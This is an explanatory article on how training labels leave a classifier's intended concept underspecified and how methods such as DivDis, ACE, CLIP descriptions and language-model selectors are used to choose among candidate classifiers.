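# Using Language Descriptions and Pretrained Models to Choose Which Concept a Classifier Was Meant to Learn

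## Why training labels can leave the intended concept open

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. In supervised learning, a person labels example inputs with the right classes instead of writing the sorting rule, and an algorithm adjusts a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs match the labels. The person wants the classifier to learn a particular distinction, the *intended concept*, and apply it to new inputs, including ones unlike the training examples. The labels specify that distinction only for the training examples, so several rules can match every label and still give different answers on new inputs. Choosing among those rules requires information beyond the labels. Researchers have built methods that learn one classifier for each such rule, and others that use written descriptions and pretrained models to choose among those classifiers.

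The image benchmark HappyFaces is a simple example of the problem. Each picture is a face with a word across it. In the labelled part, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face the word SAD, so a network that detects smiles and a network that reads words both fit the labels perfectly. Given an unsmiling face with HAPPY across it, an ordinary network would probably go by the word, because the lettering is more prominent than the expression. That is a bad mistake if the task was to recognise emotions but correct if the task was to read text, and the labels are equally compatible with both tasks. A *shortcut* is an unintended feature that predicts the label in training and fails elsewhere, so whether the word or the smile is the shortcut depends on what the person who set the task wanted.

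Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a more natural-looking example, the Waterbirds dataset, by combining bird photographs with new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), gulls, pelicans, mallards and similar species count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, while the backgrounds show oceans and lakes or bamboo and broadleaf forest. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background, but in the test pictures each kind appears equally often on both. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on this data had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training data. Its *worst-group accuracy*,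 the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and unintended feature, such as waterbirds on land, was 60.0%.

In the original Waterbirds, the labels are weak evidence for the bird over the background, since a rule that uses only the background gets about 5% of the training pictures wrong. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) removed that evidence by dropping the 240 pictures in which bird and background conflict, leaving only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. *AIM* (2025) lists this version as Waterbirds-100%. The background now matches the label on every training example, which is a *complete spurious correlation*. An ordinary network trained on the remaining pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 7.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because a network that sorts by background gets most pictures wrong when the background misleads. The method of *Just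 Train Twice* reached 26.5% and the method of Sagawa and colleagues 47.1%. Both methods give extra weight to training examples that break the correlation, but this version has no such examples.

Milder versions of this problem occur in real-world data. Many chest X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Lee and colleagues measured this effect using the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.904 on patients with a drain, but only 0.717 on patients without one, whom a diagnosis would help.

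### The set of functions that fit

Lee and colleagues call data of this sort *underspecified*, with reference to D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Several different functions fit the training data equally well, and the data offer no further reason to prefer one. A definition makes this exact. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the functions that the model can represent and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the expected loss of $f$ on the distribution $p$ that produced the training data. The near-optimal set is

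$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f)\le\varepsilon\},$$

that is, every function that does almost perfectly on data like the training data, with a small $\varepsilon$ setting how much "almost" allows. Under a complete spurious correlation the shortcut classifier belongs to this set even at $\varepsilon=0$. More pictures from the same source would not remove it, and neither would the usual check on held-out data, because all members of the set score about the same there. Ordinary training still returns a single function. What breaks the tie is the network's own bias toward simple, conspicuous features, which has no particular connection to what anybody intended.

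The near-optimal set is far too large to search directly. Lee and colleagues reduce it using a separate collection of unlabelled inputs from the setting where the classifier will be used. They treat two functions as the same if their predictions match on every unlabelled input. For $n$ inputs and two classes, this leaves at most $2^n$ patterns of predictions, which differ only on inputs the classifier can be expected to meet. The unlabelled inputs on which the candidate classifiers give different answers form their *disagreement set*. For a perfect smile detector and a perfect word reader, this set consists of the faces whose expression and word conflict.

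A second quantity describes the concepts themselves. The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the underlying concepts come apart. For two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ and a distribution $p_T$ of unlabelled inputs, the definition in Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, comes to

$$r=\Pr_{x\sim p_T}\left[C_1(x)\ne C_2(x)\right].$$

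If all four combinations of expression and word are equally common, the mix rate is $r=0.5$. Anyone with two trained classifiers can compute their disagreement set, but measuring the mix rate directly requires labels for both concepts, so a practitioner usually has to guess it. At $r=0$, the unlabelled data are as uninformative as the labelled data, and comparing predictions on them cannot distinguish the concepts.

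### DivDis: several heads with independent predictions

The method of Lee and colleagues, DivDis, trains several classifiers on one shared network. The shared part turns a picture into a list of features, and $N$ separate output layers, the *heads*, each turn those features into a prediction. Each head $f_i$ is a candidate for the intended concept. Every training step uses one batch of labelled and one batch of unlabelled inputs, and the algorithm minimises

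$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(f_i),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights that the user sets. The term $H$ is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is small when a head gives high probability to the correct labels. It keeps every head inside the near-optimal set. The term $I$ is the mutual information between the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$ of two heads on the unlabelled inputs:

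$$I(f_i,f_j)=D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(\hat{y}_i,\hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\right).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. The formula compares how often each pair of predictions occurs with how often it would occur if the two heads were statistically independent, and it is zero when one head's output carries no information about the other's. The optional last term, $R$, keeps the proportion of inputs that each head assigns to each class near a preset value, so that a head cannot lower the loss by putting every unlabelled input in one class.

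A simpler penalty that only discouraged agreement could leave both heads relying on the same feature. If one head reads the word, the other can disagree with it on every unlabelled picture by also reading the word and outputting the opposite class. A mutual information penalty is as high for this pair as for two identical heads, since with balanced classes both pairs have the maximum value, $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. The mutual information between a word reader and a smile detector is 0 on an evenly mixed set.

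Lee and colleagues trained two DivDis heads on a two-dimensional toy problem. For roughly the first hundred training steps, both heads drew nearly the same boundary, but they then learned rules that rely on different coordinates. On fully correlated Waterbirds, the better of two DivDis heads had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with only 36.0% for the better of two independently trained networks. Choosing the better of two therefore does not explain all of the gain. Two networks that differ only in their random starting point tend to learn the same conspicuous feature.

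DivDis does not always find every concept, though. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues tiled pictures from four image collections so that all four tiles matched the label. With four heads, the best head for the tile of handwritten digits was right 99.4% of the time. The best head for the tile from CIFAR, a collection of small object photographs, was right 53.4% of the time, against an upper bound of 68.7% and a chance level of 50%. If the CIFAR tile had been the intended concept, choosing among the four heads could not have recovered it.

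### ACE: disagreement on the top-ranked inputs

The independence penalty also assumes that word and expression are close to independent in the unlabelled data. If they conflict on only 10% of the unlabelled faces, a perfect word reader and a perfect smile detector will agree on the other 90%, so their outputs will be strongly dependent. With balanced classes, their mutual information is about 0.37, more than half the value for two identical heads. Two wrong heads with less dependent outputs would have a lower loss than the two correct ones.

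Daniels and colleagues drop the demand for independence. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), presses for disagreement only on the inputs where the heads already come closest to disagreeing. Two heads with classes 0 and 1 can disagree in two patterns: head one outputs 0 and head two outputs 1, or the reverse. For each pattern the algorithm computes, for every unlabelled input, the probability that the current heads produce it, which is the product of the two heads' probabilities. It ranks the inputs by this number, keeps the top $k$, and treats the pattern as if it were the correct label there. Leaving out optional weights, the loss on unlabelled data is

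$$\mathcal{L}_T=\frac{1}{k_{01}}\sum_{x\in \text{Top}(0,1)}\left[\ell(0\mid x,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x,\theta_2)\right]+\frac{1}{k_{10}}\sum_{x\in \text{Top}(1,0)}\left[\ell(1\mid x,\theta_1)+\ell(0\mid x,\theta_2)\right],$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two heads and $\ell(y\mid x,\theta)$ is large when a head gives class $y$ a low probability. The full objective is $\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_S+\mathcal{L}_T$, in which $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the ordinary classification loss of both heads on the labelled data. Inputs below the cut contribute nothing to $\mathcal{L}_T$, so the heads can go on agreeing about them. After each update the algorithm ranks the inputs again.

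The user fixes $k$ by setting a lower bound on the mix rate. With 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a bound of 0.1, divided evenly, ACE asks for confident disagreement on 50 pictures in each pattern. Daniels and colleagues prove, for two concepts, that the true pair attains the lowest possible value of this loss exactly when the bound for each pattern is no higher than that pattern's real frequency. The corresponding condition for DivDis is much narrower. The mix rate has to equal

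$$r^{*}=q_1^0q_2^1+q_1^1q_2^0,$$

where $q_i^y$ is the share of unlabelled inputs that concept $i$ puts in class $y$; for balanced classes that means exactly 0.5. For D-BAT, a related method that pushes the heads to disagree on every unlabelled input, the mix rate has to be 1. Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, since wrong pairs of heads may reach the same minimum.

The experiments mostly support the analysis. Daniels and colleagues took six fully correlated datasets of images, text and toy data, varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data from 0.1 to 1.0, and ran every setting with three random seeds. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1 and lost accuracy as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it beat them at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0. *Unraveling the Key Components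 of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) had already found that neither DivDis nor D-BAT is best in all cases and that both depend heavily on the make-up of the unlabelled data.

So ACE is also sensitive to the mix rate, but it has the advantage that its assumption is a number the user can see and change. Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating that number by raising the bound until the loss on held-out data gets markedly worse. However, they chose their threshold knowing the true mix rate and the test results, and they call it somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that the heads may learn to disagree about an unrelated feature, which would produce a disagreement set that has little to do with the intended concept.

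### Finding the candidates and choosing one

Suppose training goes perfectly, and one head follows the word while the other follows the expression. Swapping the two heads does not change the DivDis loss, because it treats all heads alike. The same holds for ACE when both patterns have the same weight and $k$. Training therefore produces both heads without identifying which one learned the intended concept.

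Daniels and colleagues build this gap into the error they set out to minimise:

$$\epsilon=\sum_{i=1}^{F}\Pr_{x\sim p_T}\left[C_{\pi(i)}(x)\ne\hat{y}_i(x)\right].$$

Here $F$ is the number of concepts and $\pi$ is the true match between classifiers and concepts, an unknown permutation. There are two possible matches with two heads and twenty-four with four. They describe learning the whole set of classifiers as an intermediate goal, after which a small amount of labelled data can pick out the wanted one. Their experiments use the true test labels to decide which head to score on which concept, so the results on the mix rate measure whether good candidates exist, not whether a user without those labels could tell them apart. Even a user who knows $\pi$, and so knows that head one reads words and head two detects smiles, still needs to know which of the two the task called for.

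A single correct label can be enough to choose between two heads. For an unsmiling face with HAPPY written across it, the word reader predicts happy and the smile detector predicts sad. Because there are only two classes, any label a person gives matches exactly one head. A "sad" label rules out the word reader without anyone having to work out what either head learned. Labeling a smiling face with HAPPY across it would not help, because the label would match both heads. With more than two heads, each label only separates those that match it from those that don't, so telling $N$ heads apart takes at least $\log_2 N$ labels.

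DivDis uses this in a procedure Lee and colleagues call active querying. The procedure scores each unlabelled input by the total distance between the heads' predictions, $\sum_{i\neq j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|$. A person labels the few inputs with the highest scores, and the procedure chooses the head that is most accurate on them. In a task that joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, one label was enough to find the better head. But heads make mistakes, so one correct label can also lead to the wrong choice. If a smile detector misread the only labelled face, the procedure would choose the word reader instead. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels to choose between two heads in most of their experiments.

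A person can also label unlabelled inputs drawn at random. This can happen before any training, because the inputs do not depend on the heads, but it wastes labels: at a mix rate of 10%, about nine in ten fall where two accurate heads agree. Lee and colleagues give a bound for this case. To pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, it suffices to have

$$m=\frac{2(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

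random labels, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error between the best head and the runner-up. For two heads and 95% confidence this comes to 36 labels when the gap is 0.5 and 877 when it is 0.1. Those are guarantees for unfavourable cases, and the experiments needed far fewer. With four labelled examples from the new setting, DivDis did better on fully correlated data than two methods that spent 128 such labels on further training.

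The remaining option needs no new labels. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the regions in a picture that matter most for a head's output, and a person compares those regions with the feature that ought to matter. On the digit-and-photograph task, one head's heat map covered the digit and the other's covered the photograph, even on a training picture for which both heads predicted the same class. Lee and colleagues could choose between the heads from a single picture because they already knew that the photograph was the intended feature. Stored outlines of the relevant objects could be used for this comparison instead of a person, if somebody has drawn them. Heat maps show little more than where a feature is. One of the celebrity-photograph tasks in the same paper pairs a slightly open mouth with lipstick, and the heat maps for both candidates would presumably highlight the same part of the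 face.

### How CLIP matches pictures to descriptions

A person can also state the intended concept in words. Applying those words to pictures requires a *vision-language model*, which is trained on images paired with text. The standard one in this literature is CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images and accompanying texts from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Both kinds of embedding lie in the same space, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence, using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image–text pairs and raises the similarity of the true pairs while lowering that of the roughly one billion mismatched combinations.

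CLIP can then classify pictures without any training examples for the task. The user writes a description $t_c$ for each class $c$, for instance "A photo of a waterbird." and "A photo of a landbird." With $u(x)$ for the embedding of the picture and $v(t_c)$ for that of the description, CLIP's probability for class $c$ is

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(s\cos(u(x),v(t_c))\right)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\left(s\cos(u(x),v(t_{c'}))\right)}.$$

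The class with the highest probability is the *zero-shot prediction*. The scale $s$ is learned in training and capped at 100. At that cap, similarities of 0.27 and 0.25 become probabilities of 88% and 12%, so a small difference in angle can produce a confident-looking answer. The probabilities also depend on which descriptions CLIP is given. If it has only the two bird descriptions, their probabilities will add up to 100% even for a photograph of a bus.

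Zero-shot CLIP classified 76.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, matching a well-known network trained on the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled images. Across 20 datasets, it matched, on average, a classifier trained on CLIP's image features with four labelled examples per class. Radford and colleagues suggest this is because an image contains many visual concepts, so a few examples are consistent with many hypotheses about the class, whereas a description can specify the concept directly. This explanation closely fits HappyFaces.

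"A photo of a smiling person" describes the expression but not the lettering. A user could run CLIP on the disagreement set and keep the head that matches its zero-shot predictions more often, without human labels at that stage. The choice then depends on how CLIP classifies these conflicting images, and CLIP itself tends to read words that appear in an image.

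## What a description says and what the pretrained model fills in

Comparing the heads with CLIP's zero-shot predictions is one way to choose between them. A person who labels a few conflicting faces makes the same kind of choice, and a language model could make it too after reading an account of what each head responds to. A *selector* is whatever chooses among the candidates. Given candidates $f_1,\dots,f_N$, a description $d$ of the task and a collection $U$ of unlabelled inputs, it is a function

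$$S(f_1,\dots,f_N;\,d,\,U)\in\{1,\dots,N\}$$

that returns the number of one candidate. The training labels are not among its inputs, because every candidate already fits them. The person who set the task can act as selector without $d$, since that person knows which concept was intended. A pretrained model has only the description, the pictures, and whatever it picked up in pretraining about how people use words and what they usually want classified.

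### The prior odds decide the choice

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that background. Let $D$ be the labelled training data, and let $f_1$ and $f_2$ also stand for the hypotheses that the person intended the concept behind the first or the second candidate. If the labels and the description are independent once the intention is fixed, then

$$\frac{P(f_1\mid D,d)}{P(f_2\mid D,d)}=\frac{P(D\mid f_1)}{P(D\mid f_2)}\cdot\frac{P(f_1\mid d)}{P(f_2\mid d)}.$$

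The left side is the posterior odds, the relative probability of the two intentions given all the evidence. The ratio containing $D$ on the right compares how well each intention predicts the labels, and the ratio containing only $d$ is the prior odds given the description. The smile detector and the word reader both predict every training label on HappyFaces, so the ratio containing $D$ is exactly 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

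In the original Waterbirds data, by contrast, bird and background conflict in 240 pictures. Suppose each label matches the intended concept with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Each of these pictures then multiplies the odds for the bird by 0.99/0.01 = 99. Together they multiply the odds by $99^{240}$, a number with 479 digits, which would outweigh any reasonable prior preference for the background. Without them the factor is 1, and even a slight prior preference for the background makes it the more probable concept.

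The cancellation also requires that the person would have gathered the same pictures under either intention, which may be false. Someone who wanted to recognise emotions would have little reason to print words across the faces, so the presence of the words is a hint that they matter. A selector that draws this inference relies on an assumption about how people build datasets, and that assumption also comes from outside the labels.

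Applying Bayes' rule again splits the prior odds:

$$\frac{P(f_1\mid d)}{P(f_2\mid d)}=\frac{P(d\mid f_1)}{P(d\mid f_2)}\cdot\frac{P(f_1)}{P(f_2)}.$$

The ratio containing $d$ measures how much more likely a person would be to write these words if they wanted the first concept than if they wanted the second. The other ratio is the default odds, before anyone has written a description. Suppose a model's default odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the word reader. If people who want expressions judged write a certain phrase 20 times as often as people who want lettering read, that phrase changes the odds to 5 to 1 in favour of the smile detector. A phrase that both groups write equally often leaves the odds at 4 to 1 for the word reader. With another model, whose default odds are 4 to 1 for the smile detector, the same phrase would lead to choosing the smile detector instead.

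The user provides information through the words they choose, and the model adds an assumption about the default odds. Strictly, the model's estimate of how likely someone who meant a given concept would be to write those words is also an assumption, since something has to interpret the words. A later section takes up the philosophical argument about this. In practice, experiments can separate the two contributions by changing either the words or the model, keeping the other fixed, and checking whether the selected concept changes. "Assumption" here means only a regularity in how a model gets from words to predictions. CLIP computes none of the probabilities above, but a selector that picks the smile detector acts as if the odds for it were better than even.

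### Four descriptions of the same faces

If HappyFaces came with no description, only the default odds would be left. CLIP could not make a prediction, because it needs a text for each class. A language model that accepts images could use them to pick a head, but its pick would reflect the model's own tendencies and contain no information about the user's task.

The description "happy", with "sad" for the other class, gives CLIP something to compare but barely narrows the choice, because "happy" is both a mood and a word printed across some of the faces. Users who want to classify expressions and users who want to classify the printed words could easily write the same description. Since their training data is also the same, any selector must return the same head to both groups, and that head will be wrong for one of them. If a share $q$ of the people who write "happy" want to classify expressions,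 no selector can be right for more than a share $\max(q,1-q)$ of them. A better model might estimate $q$ more accurately, but it could not exceed this limit without more information from the user.

In "a happy person", the adjective describes the person. The phrase in its ordinary sense doesn't fit an unsmiling face under the word HAPPY, and a user who wanted the classifier to read the lettering would rarely choose it. The user's wording therefore supplies most of the information needed to choose between the two heads, but the model still has to connect being happy with smiling, which the phrase doesn't mention. That connection is harmless with only these two heads, but it would matter if a third had learned to detect bright clothing or raised eyebrows. A selector can also interpret the phrase as the user meant it and still match it to the wrong pictures, as CLIP may do when it responds to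 the printed word.

The description "Judge the expression, ignore any writing" names the intended feature and rules out its rival, so the default odds hardly affect the choice between these two heads. But the user has to know that writing is the rival to exclude it, and they probably learn this by looking at the disagreement set first. The description also works only if the selector follows instructions. CLIP treats a text as a possible caption, so the words "ignore any writing" could well raise the similarity to pictures that contain writing.

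### What people and models assume when examples are ambiguous

Researchers have measured default odds in language models by giving them examples that fit two rules. They usually use in-context learning, in which the prompt contains a few labelled examples and the model labels a new input without further training. The language model is then the classifier and does not choose among heads, but the experiment still shows which feature it tends to use when the labels favour neither. The main studies are from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now long out of date, so their percentages should not be applied to current systems.

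Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built a benchmark called AmbiBench from template sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon." Each sentence has two features that could determine whether its label is X or Y, in this case the kind of subject (animal or human) and the kind of place (outdoor or indoor). Other sentences pair a religious or secular leader with the gender of a pronoun, or a proper noun with a negation, which makes six tasks in all. People and models saw two labelled sentences, one of each class, and then labelled a third. The two examples could not identify the feature, so only the instruction could. An informative instruction named the feature, while an uninformative one replaced it with "[category withheld]".

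With the feature withheld, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. However, people were right every time when the label depended on whether the sentence contained "not". The models had no such preference. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people have a built-in bias that makes negation stand out. The same bias would lead to wrong answers whenever the proper noun was the intended feature and the two features conflicted. The sample was small, with 84 people across the two instruction conditions, or about seven per task and condition, and each person saw only one prompt. Still, the result suggests that people also fill in what an instruction leaves out, and that they may fill it in differently from a model.

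When the description named the feature, people scored perfectly on all but one task. Two of OpenAI's models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Both were large and had been trained further on human feedback. Models with only one of these advantages did poorly, including the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Informative descriptions therefore did little to help most of the models.

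In a second experiment, Tamkin and colleagues gave models and people up to twenty labelled sentences, one at a time, with no informative instruction. The two features varied independently, so each sentence after the first had an even chance of separating the two rules. The chance that the task is still ambiguous is 1 in 16 after five sentences and about 1 in 500,000 after twenty. The comparison was an ideal Bayesian learner, which guesses until the examples separate the rules and is always right after that. The best model beat the 96 human participants, but all the models fell considerably short of the ideal learner. If the spurious correlation were complete, even the ideal learner would have to keep guessing, however many examples it saw.

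How a model handles ambiguity also depends on its training. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the remaining two, where it caught up with text-davinci-002. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not help. Someone who downloads or rents a model usually doesn't know whether its training included ambiguous examples like these.

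Asking the model what it has assumed does not reliably help. Tamkin and colleagues gave the two best models twenty examples and then asked them to name the withheld category. The models could sometimes do this for religious leaders and proper nouns but had trouble with the other features, even some for which they had labelled the sentences well.

In a more practical example from the same paper, a user asks a language model to write commands that create storage areas, called buckets, on Amazon's cloud service. The two examples in the prompt are for people with Japanese names, and both commands happen to place the bucket in a Japanese data-centre region. The next request is for Margaret Richards. The user doesn't specify a location, and might want all buckets in Japan or each bucket near its owner. text-davinci-002 switched to another region far more often for White American names than for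 Indian or Greek ones. When the prompt included one more example, with a name of the same origin and a bucket in Japan, the model almost always chose Japan for other names of that origin. The user had not described any rule about names, and might never have noticed the model following one in a long command with many settings.

### The same examples with different models and different words

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested a situation closer to the one on HappyFaces. Each prompt had sixteen examples, eight per class, and two features matched the label on all of them. The two features conflicted on all 1,200 test inputs, so the test set was a disagreement set for the two rules. The researchers measured the share of test inputs on which the model followed each feature. The two shares add up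 to 100%, so 50% means no preference.

When the sentiment of reviews was correlated with length, punctuation or a particular word, both the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 generally classified by sentiment. When the toxicity of online comments was correlated with a feature such as the religion or gender mentioned, neither model clearly favored toxicity or the other feature. The two models differed sharply on tasks involving pairs of texts. One of these was MultiNLI, where the standard task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When this relation was correlated with genre (government documents or fiction), GPT-3 classified by genre on 87.9% of the inputs where the two conflicted, and text-davinci-002 on only 28.7%. The prompts were of the same kind and contained no description, so the difference comes from the models themselves.

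Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward one feature by adding an instruction that named it, or by replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words for its values, such as "short" and "long" for length. The table gives the share of MultiNLI inputs with conflicting features on which each model followed the alternative feature instead of the standard one. Each value in the steered columns is the starting value plus the reported change.

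| Alternative feature | GPT-3, no steering | text-davinci-002, no steering | text-davinci-002, instruction | text-davinci-002, label words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre: government or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% | 70.7% | 95.5% |
| Genre: government or telephone | 89.1% | 39.5% | 80.8% | 97.7% |
| Sentence length | 52.3% | 27.3% | 34.1% | 22.8% |
| Presence of a negation | 41.9% | 34.7% | 63.4% | 33.8% |
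| Words shared by both sentences | 69.5% | 39.2% | 35.4% | 36.0% |

Wording can change the model's choice. When the shares are converted to odds, the instruction about government and fiction multiplied the odds for genre by about 6, and the label words multiplied them by more than 50. But text-davinci-002 still followed the standard relation on about two thirds of the inputs when instructed to go by length, and an instruction about shared words had a slightly negative effect. The model responded less to instructions about features that have little to do with a sentence's meaning, even though they stated the user's wishes no less clearly than the ones about genre. Averaged over all tasks and alternative features, an instruction raised the share for text-davinci-002 from 30.5% to 54.7%, which is still close to chance. For the original GPT-3, instructions lowered the share by 2.4 points.

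So an explicit description does not guarantee that the user's information decides the outcome. In the thought experiment, "judge the expression, ignore any writing" ruled out the word reader. That assumption would have been too generous for a selector like these older models, which might accept such a sentence for a familiar feature and mostly disregard it for an unusual one. This is a problem because users depend most on the description when the concept they intend is unusual, since a model's default odds will often favour a conventional concept anyway.

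Another result from the same experiments limits how literally we can take the Bayesian account. Si and colleagues replaced half of the sixteen examples with ones in which the features conflicted and the label followed the intended feature. With the 1% error rate used above, eight such examples would multiply the odds in favour of that feature by $99^8$, or roughly nine quadrillion. Yet text-davinci-002's average share for the alternative features rose only to 51.6%, less than with the instruction alone. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may partly consist of recognising a known task rather than learning a rule from the examples. We can use Bayes' rule to identify what must settle the choice when the labels cannot, but a given model may not weigh evidence as the rule requires.

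### When a class name has two meanings

The descriptions given to CLIP are usually much shorter than these instructions, often just a class name in a template. "A photo of a crane" could mean a bird or a machine. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for cases where CLIP responded wrongly to such names. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an embedding into a small number of active components, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. For each ImageNet class name, they calculated how much each component normally contributed to the similarity between the name and pictures of that class. They then took pictures from other classes that also scored high for that name, and flagged components whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above normal. A typical flagged component responds to construction machinery and raises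 the score for "crane".

Dreyer and colleagues inspected the flagged components by hand and counted 76 failures due to words with several meanings, 78 due to compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 involving writing in the picture, and 57 involving objects or backgrounds that merely accompany the class. They were searching for failures and started from one version of CLIP, so these counts are not error rates. Larger versions did better on the resulting test but still had the problem.

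The effect of better wording depended on the kind of failure. Dreyer and colleagues replaced the short class names with ImageNet's full ones, which often add a synonym or an explanation, and measured how well CLIP could separate true pictures from misleading ones. The AUC rose by 0.135 (standard error 0.028) for words with several meanings and by 0.060 for compound nouns, but changed by only −0.001 (standard error 0.011) for features that merely accompany the class. A fuller name specifies which kind of crane the user means, but it does not remove CLIP's association between a class and its usual surroundings. Adding a generic template such as "an image of a" had no clear effect for words with several meanings (a change of 0.020, standard error 0.032), as expected, since the template contains no information about the class.

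Dreyer and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on CLIP's embeddings of labelled pictures. These classifiers handled double meanings much better than the text prompts did, but they handled accompanying features worse. Words and labelled pictures are evidently ambiguous in different ways. A few photographs of wading birds labelled "crane" show that the bird is meant and not the machine, which the word alone does not. But if all those birds are standing in a marsh, the photographs also link the label to the marsh, which the word does not do, at least by its meaning.

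The training labels cannot separate the candidates, but they may help reveal a misread description. A user can first run the zero-shot classifier on the labelled pictures. If CLIP matches "crane" to the machine, it will probably do badly on pictures of birds, and the user can reword the description. The check works only for misreadings that conflict with the labels. On HappyFaces, both readings of "happy", the expression and the lettering, give the right answer on every training picture, so the check would miss the ambiguity that matters for choosing between those heads.

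### Descriptions written by a language model

Users rarely write long descriptions, so several methods have a language model expand the class names. Which details are useful depends on the classes being compared. Esfandiarpoor and Bach (2023), in *Follow-up Differential Descriptions*, give the example of a sparrow, whose brown colour distinguishes it from a goldfinch. A wren is also brown, so the sparrow's conical bill is more useful for telling those two apart.

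Their method, FuDD, first has CLIP classify a picture in the ordinary way and keeps the $k$ classes with the highest similarity. For each pair of these classes, a language model lists visible differences and writes matching captions. For two kinds of albatross, one caption mentions a yellow bill and the other a pink one. If $T_c$ is the set of captions that distinguish class $c$ from the other remaining classes, FuDD represents the class by the average of their embeddings,

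$$h_c=\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t\in T_c}v(t),$$

and assigns the picture to the remaining class whose $h_c$ is closest. With $k=10$ there are 45 pairs to compare, and each class gets nine sets of captions.

Describing how classes differ improves accuracy, but usually not by much. On twelve image collections, FuDD was on average 1.44 percentage points more accurate with a smaller version of CLIP, and 2.41 points with a larger one, than a method whose language model described each class separately. The largest gain was 13.95 points, on the satellite images of EuroSAT, but this overstates the benefit because the separate descriptions did worse there than using no description. They scored 46.69%, compared with 56.82% for the bare template "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and 60.64% for FuDD. When Esfandiarpoor and Bach compared captions that distinguish the classes with captions that describe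 attributes the classes share, the distinguishing captions were better on all nine collections tested, by between 0.03 and 2.55 points.

Changing the wording can have effects of similar size even when it adds no information about the classes. Replacing the single template with an average over 80 generic ones raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 40.87% to 46.76% for the smaller CLIP model and lowered it from 56.82% to 54.27% for the larger one. If two heads agree with the zero-shot predictions almost equally often, such a change could change which one is chosen.

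FuDD also shows that the text in a prompt doesn't always carry information from the user. The user supplies only the class names, and the language model determines which differences are mentioned. This is fairly safe for factual differences, such as those between the bills of two albatross species. It might not be safe for Waterbirds. If a language model were asked how photographs of waterbirds and landbirds differ, its answer could reasonably include a lake in the background, and the selector's description would then contain the feature the user wanted to exclude. The captions also depend on which language model writes them. When Esfandiarpoor and Bach used a small version of Llama 2, a freely available language model, fine-tuning it further raised accuracy by up to 23.41 points on the collections with rare or abstract classes.

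A more recent remedy for double meanings has a similar problem. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) gives examples from widely used image collections, in which "tie" typically means a necktie, "mask" a face mask and "marker" a marker pen. Its procedure asks ChatGPT which broader category each name belongs to and adds the answer to the labelling prompt, in the form "C is a type of M". It also asks whether the name has several meanings and which other categories in the collection look most similar. The question about the broader category includes only the name, so if ChatGPT takes "tie" to be a kind of sports result, the added sentence will make the prompt more specific but wrong. The list of similar-looking categories is better evidence because it draws on the categories that the makers of the collection chose.

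### Concepts that are hard to put into words

Even a longer, more careful description may not be enough for some concepts. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) identifies 65 concepts for which there appears to be a limit on how well words can convey them to language models with similar training. Earlier studies had measured agreement between people on 37 of these concepts and found moderate or high agreement on 76% of them. For instance, trained annotators largely agree about whom a dark-humour meme is aimed at (κ = 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) and about personal self-disclosure in forum posts (κ = 0.88).

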